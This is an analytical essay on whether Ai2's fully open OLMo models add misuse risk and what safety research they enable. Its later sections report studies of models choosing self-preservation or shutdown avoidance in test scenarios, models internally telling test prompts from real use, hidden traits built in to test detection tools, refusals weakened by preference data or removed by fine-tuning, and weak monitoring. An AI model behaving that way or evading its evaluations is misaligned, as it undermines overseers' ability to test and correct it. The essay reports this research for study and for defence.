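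The example assumes that every release adds risk, which is often untrue. Criminals can pick the best model they can run, so a new model that is no better than existing ones doesn't improve their chances. If only three of the ten releases improved on what was available, the total would rise by 0.3 points instead of a full point. Most of the increase would come from developers whose releases improve on the best open models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the most capable, and most such models are Chinese. OLMo probably adds almost no risk, provided that it trails other models of its size in the abilities that matter.

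### Whether data and recipes add risk

Ai2 publishes far more than weights, including training data and code, and the comparison with other models is weaker for these materials. When the first OLMo came out, Willison (2024) thought it might be the best model available with a fully documented training set. Comparable weights were easy to find in early 2024, but it was hard to find any released with all their training data. The added risk of publishing the data and code therefore depends on what they let an attacker do that the weights alone would not.

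The materials Ai2 publishes alongside OLMo's weights offer little help in removing refusals, since the weights are enough for that. The published code might help more with making a model better at something dangerous. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with a budget of millions of dollars and good software for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. Ai2 gives such software away and says its improvements made this kind of training four times faster. An attacker could try adapting it to a stronger model than OLMo. However, other groups have published their own methods, and the attacker would still need the money, suitable training data and considerable skill.

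Open data could also weaken the filtering of dangerous material from training data, which Tse and colleagues regard as among the most durable safeguards because a user cannot reactivate knowledge that the model never learned. If the filtered data are public, an attacker can see what is missing and try to add it. This hardly matters for the present OLMo models, because Olmo 3.1 Think's score of about 67% on WMDP, where guessing would give about 25%, suggests that much of the relevant knowledge is still in the model. It is also unclear how well filtering works. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets before training gpt-oss, and the model did about as well on biology tests as a similar one trained without that reduction.

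The corpus carries a privacy risk because anyone can search it for personal details that Ai2's filters missed. Most of the text was already on the public web, so the added exposure is probably small, but if someone has since taken a page down, copies may survive in other people's downloads.

The recipes may add risk mainly by helping other developers. Groeneveld and colleagues hope that sharing them will save others from repeating the work. If it does, some of those developers will build better open models sooner, and an assessment of OLMo will not include any risk those models add. No one seems to have estimated the size of this effect.

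### The first model with a dangerous ability

A developer cannot justify releasing the first model with a dangerous ability by pointing to comparable models, because none exist yet. The case is less clear when a closed model reaches that ability first. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe, since its protections may fail. But the closed model's developer can still watch for misuse and close accounts, and defenders gain some time before others can run a similar model without restrictions. The first open model to match it ends that period, so the closed model's existence would be a poor defence of the open release.

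Z.AI was more cautious with GLM-5.3. Citing the risk of misuse, it first let approved security partners test the model under controlled conditions, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues would also consider an open model dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because so many people can alter it.

The argument regains some force once one such model is public, because a second developer who withholds a similar model does little to stop people from using the first. The least cautious developer therefore makes the crucial decision, and later developers can cite it as a precedent.

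Ai2 is unlikely to be the first to release an open model with a given dangerous ability while OLMo trails Qwen and the other leading open models. But Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may reach OpenAI's High level if progress continues at a similar pace. Ai2 could then no longer treat OLMo's small size as evidence that it is safe. It would have to test OLMo for the dangerous ability before publishing the weights, including in copies fine-tuned for harm, and compare the results with those of models people could already download.

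## What safety research full openness makes possible

Ai2 also argues that open models help people make AI safer. In August 2024, it wrote that researchers who see only a closed model's outputs can never truly learn what the model knows. It compared safety fixes for closed models to "band-aids" because each patches a narrow behaviour and often fails to last. In July 2026, it added that trust comes from letting independent researchers examine the evidence, not from a developer's assurances alone.

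When the first OLMo models came out in 2024, Nathan Lambert, then at Ai2, wrote on Interconnects that he expected research on OLMo to last longer than safety findings about ChatGPT, which hold only until OpenAI patches the model.

Anyone can study the inner workings of Llama or Qwen because their weights are public, so OLMo's particular contribution to safety research depends on studies that used its training data or checkpoints.

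### The examples Ai2 gives

Ai2's 2026 statement cites four pieces of outside research. In one, described in Ai2's *Clinical NLP using Olmo* (2025), a team at Northeastern University looked for where a model encodes a patient's gender and race. Another checked whether models' stated knowledge cutoffs, the dates their information supposedly ends, match the information they actually rely on.

In the drug-name study, Kaijie Mo of the University of Texas at Austin and colleagues tested Olmo 3 on questions about medicines. Many drug names have an ending, such as "-olol", that indicates the drug's class. The team replaced the ending, the distinctive part or both with invented syllables and compared the answers. According to Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026), the answers showed little sign of knowledge about the particular drug in 51–59% of cases, and in another 12–18%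 the model seemed to rely on the ending. The team then searched the training text and found that the rarer a drug was in it, the more the answers depended on the ending.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its earlier training text for examples that pose the same problem as a benchmark question in different words. Every problem in MBPP, a set of basic programming exercises, had at least one such duplicate, and so did 76% of the problems from the contest site CodeForces. No single cleaning method they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. They also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which Ai2 reports scores. The Olmo team has since fixed that error.

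To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned models on reworded questions from MuSR, a reasoning test. They used about four duplicates per 10,000 training examples, which they estimated to be the natural rate. Scores rose by 10 to 11 points even on MuSR questions they had not reworded, but gains of this kind mostly did not carry over to related tests. A model could look safer than it is if safety tests have the same flaw, but the study covered only tests of ability.

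Ai2's claim that a fully open model was essential in all four cases seems too strong. Mo's team could have swapped drug names on any chatbot, and finding where a model encodes race requires its weights but not its training data. The open data mattered for explaining the drug answers and for finding the duplicates at all. None of the four examples concerns severe misuse or the loss of human control over AI.

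### Tracing lost refusals to the training data

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, has used OLMo for work closer to the dispute over safeguards. Its *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, examines a fault in OLMo 2 7B. After the first step of post-training, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, it still refused the plain request but complied if the request included a formatting instruction such as a word limit.

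Xiao and Aranguri recorded the model's internal activity as it processed refusals and harmful answers, and calculated the average difference between the two. They then ranked the 378,000 training pairs by how closely the difference between the preferred and rejected answers matched it. In the top-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. They tested the explanation by changing the data and repeating the preference training:

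| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected answers in the top-ranked pairs | 78% |
| Remove the data from the worst four of the 20 models that wrote it | 84% |

Removing pairs did not lower scores in mathematics or instruction following, while swapping the answers slightly reduced the mathematics score.

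Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* studied the roughly 260,000 preference pairs in Dolci, Olmo 3's post-training collection. It predicted, before any training, which behaviours the data would strengthen or weaken, and the predictions closely matched the results (an R² of 0.9, where 1 is perfect). Many of the pairs that weakened refusals used fiction as a pretext. The researchers repaired the refusals but only partly fixed other faults, such as invented web links. Goodfire sells a product built on these techniques, so it has an interest in good results, but others can check them because Dolci is public.

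Ai2 (2026) quotes Goodfire's Leon Bergen saying that the open pipeline let the team change one component and measure the effect against official checkpoints. But much of the work also used Llama models, so the open data mattered more than OLMo's weights for those experiments.

Other researchers found a similar pattern in Olmo 3. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares twelve 7B checkpoints on two safety tests. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers, so lower is better:

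| Olmo 3 7B checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| Instruct, after the first post-training step | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Instruct, final | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| Think, after the first post-training step | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Think, final | 7.6 | 15.3 |

Preference training raised the rate in both versions. Someone with only the finished Instruct model would find it fairly safe and not know that an earlier checkpoint had been safer. Comparing the two versions can't show whether learning to reason made the Think model less safe, because Ai2 trained them on different data.

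### Studies that bear on loss of control

Some researchers worry that an advanced AI might deceive its developers or resist shutdown. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on text about misbehaving AI makes models more likely to misbehave. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and gave them scenarios with two possible actions. The bad action would help an AI preserve itself, gain resources or avoid shutdown.

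An ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time. Removing most text about AI from the training data lowered this to 31%, and adding documents about well-behaved AI, roughly 1% of the data, lowered it to 9%. The added documents also reduced bad choices from 40% to 6% on a separate set of questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents. The effect persisted after post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with the added documents. A model's choice between two written options is weak evidence of how it would act on its own.

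Tice and colleagues used Ai2's Dolci data for post-training and two Olmo models to help write the documents. They noticed that Ai2's safety data focuses on misuse, such as toxic text and dangerous requests, and does not match the deception and power-seeking in their scenarios. They think this mismatch explains why their best model became slightly worse during post-training.

Safety tests are less useful if a model can tell that it is being tested and behaves differently. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six open-weight models, including two from Olmo 3. In all six, a simple classifier could use the model's internal activity to distinguish test prompts from ordinary conversations. Its best accuracy was above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no hint that it had noticed a test.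 Olmo 3's checkpoints also allowed Heidari and colleagues to see when the distinction arose. It was already present in the base model, became clearer after the first step of post-training and then stayed stable.

Full openness can also improve how researchers test their tools. Researchers sometimes train a model to have a hidden trait and see whether a tool can find it. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), researchers built such traits into OLMo by changing its original post-training, but added them to Google's finished Gemma model through another training stage. They found that the training method strongly affects how easy a trait is to detect, so a tool that works on traits added afterwards may miss ones that arise during normal training.

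Open weights are enough for some of this research. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used narrow fine-tuning to make Olmo 3 and Llama 3.1 models misbehave. Further training with a well-behaved teacher model then restored both almost to their original state.

These four studies are all relevant to loss of control. None of the OLMo studies described here tests whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack, the misuses that critics of open weights fear most.

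### Which studies needed public weights

Structured access could have replaced full openness in some of these studies, but only if the developer had offered much more than an ordinary API.

| Study | Main materials needed | Would structured access have sufficed? |
|---|---|---|
| Spiesberger and colleagues | Training data | Yes, for the search, if the developer let outsiders search the data |
| Goodfire, on OLMo 2 | Preference data and an earlier checkpoint | Only if outsiders could also change the data and retrain the model |
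| Heidari and colleagues | Internal activity at several checkpoints | Yes, through a research API that exposed it |
| Tice and colleagues | Post-training data to use on their own models | No, since they needed a copy of the data |

A developer could therefore support some of this work by publishing its data and keeping the weights private. This would preserve much of the benefit while avoiding most of the risk that critics describe. But commercial developers rarely do this. Under structured access, they would also have to approve each study, and a company might not approve one that could show that half of a benchmark was in its training data.

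### Safeguards that survive fine-tuning

Critics object mainly that anyone can train away an open model's safeguards. Removing dangerous knowledge from a finished model is difficult. Ai2 describes a study in which Aravind Krishnan, Siva Reddy and Marius Mosbach used OLMo 7B and its training corpus to show that facts that appear often in training are harder to erase.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to keep knowledge of biological threats out of models from the start. Rather than using OLMo, they trained their own models with 6.9 billion weights, using the design of Pythia and a public collection of web text. Before training some of the models, they removed documents containing terms related to these threats. Their strongest filter removed about 8% of the main training documents. A more selective version used a classifier to return harmless documents to the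 later training data. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation.

The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones on questions about dangerous biology and about as well on other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, which took about 17 hours on two processors. The models resisted relearning the material through 10,000 training steps, whereas attackers can usually undo earlier safeguards within several hundred. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly broke one of the best post-training safeguards but did not undo the filtering.

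The protection has limits. A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone includes it in the prompt. A post-training safeguard helped against this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with such a prompt. Filtering also seems to work for specialised knowledge but not for tendencies such as producing toxic text. The models were weak for their size, and O'Brien and colleagues tested them with multiple-choice questions, not practical tasks. They also admit that an attacker who can manage 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably manage thousands more. They expect attackers to have more trouble getting good training data, since the material they used cost its makers more than $200,000.

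*Deep Ignorance* is still the best evidence here that a developer can build a lasting safeguard into an open-weight model. It also shows the value of open research, because Tice and colleagues used its unfiltered model as their baseline. But O'Brien and colleagues withheld their filtered training data as a precaution, so their release is less open than OLMo's. Ai2 does not seem to have given OLMo similar protection, judging by Olmo 3.1 Think's WMDP score.

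### Outside testers inside closed companies

Critics of open weights can reply that outsiders don't need public weights to examine a model. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

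OpenAI followed in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, the company that traced OLMo's lost refusals. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) shows what private evidence can add. METR tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples left out of the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR learned something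 important about a leading model that no study of OLMo could have revealed, but other researchers can't check those examples and have to trust METR's judgement.

Privileged access is probably better for assessing the most capable models, while open materials are probably better for letting many people test and correct each other's findings, so neither can fully replace the other.

### Where findings on OLMo may not hold

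OLMo trails the leading closed models by a wide margin, so a finding about it may not apply to them. Size can matter even within the OLMo family. Goodfire found that preference training weakened refusals more in the 32B version of OLMo 2 than in the 7B version. Heidari and colleagues saw a late rise in answers that hinted at being tested only in the larger Olmo 3 model, where such answers made up just 6.1% of the total. A frontier model's output, by contrast, referred to being tested so often that an outside evaluator they cite declined to judge the model's alignment.

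Results may also apply to only one model family. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that during post-training, Olmo 3's explanations became more useful for predicting its behaviour, but cautions that other models may differ.

Even with all the training data, researchers can't always explain a model's behaviour. OlmoTrace, an Ai2 tool, searches the data for exact phrases from a model's answer. Willison (2025), in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, asked the 32B Think model for a short biography of himself. It falsely described him as a co-founder of the AI company Cohere and an employee of Anthropic. OlmoTrace returned documents that shared stock phrases with the answer, such as "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", but had nothing to do with him. An exact match shows that the words occur in the training data, which is weak evidence that the document caused the answer.

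More elaborate methods can fail too. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Rosser and Lee described fine-tuning Olmo 3 7B on a small sample of its post-training data and trying to remove seven behaviours. They used several methods to rank the examples by how likely they were to cause each behaviour, deleted the top 10% or 25%, and trained the model again. For most behaviours, this worked no better than deleting examples at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples told users that their feelings were valid, yet removing the top 10% did not make the model say so less often.

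Refusal was the clear exception, which fits Goodfire's success. Rosser and Lee suspect the model had already learned most of the other behaviours before post-training. Their cheaper version of the training may have affected the result, but the result suggests that developers can't count on fixing every fault by finding and deleting a few bad examples.

### The supply of fully open models

Outside researchers depend on someone continuing to build fully open models, and Ai2 lost much of the OLMo team in 2026. GeekWire reported in May that at least ten former Ai2 staff had joined Microsoft, including the chief executive, Ali Farhadi, and OLMo's Hanna Hajishirzi, Dirk Groeneveld, Luca Soldaini and Kyle Lo. They now work on Microsoft's advanced models.

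Money was part of the reason. Ai2's board chair, Bill Hilf, said a non-profit could hardly afford research on extremely large models. In March, GeekWire cited people who expected Ai2's main funder to favour practical uses of AI over building open models, although the funder said its strategy was still under development. Ai2 still has a five-year, $152 million project for open scientific models, funded by the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia. Noah Smith, who leads the project, has stayed at Ai2.

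In the farewell post on Interconnects, Lambert described Ai2's best work as research infrastructure and was pleased to find many graduate students building on OLMo. But Lambert also thought fully open post-training methods were "about as far behind as they ever have been" and falling further behind. If open methods fall too far behind, researchers will learn less from studying OLMo about how companies make their current models safe.

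Ai2's *Latest research* lists nine posts from mid-October to mid-November 2026. Most are about benchmarks, climate and satellite models, and tools for researchers, and none presents a new Olmo language model. Olmicro followed at the end of November, the first of four releases Ai2 planned for one week. The Olmicro models share one design and training recipe, so researchers can compare how abilities develop at different sizes.

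Olmicro consists only of base models, so anyone who wants to study refusals must do the post-training themselves. Researchers who need a larger model can use Olmo 3 or the other fully open models Ai2 compared it with, Stanford's Marin and Switzerland's Apertus.
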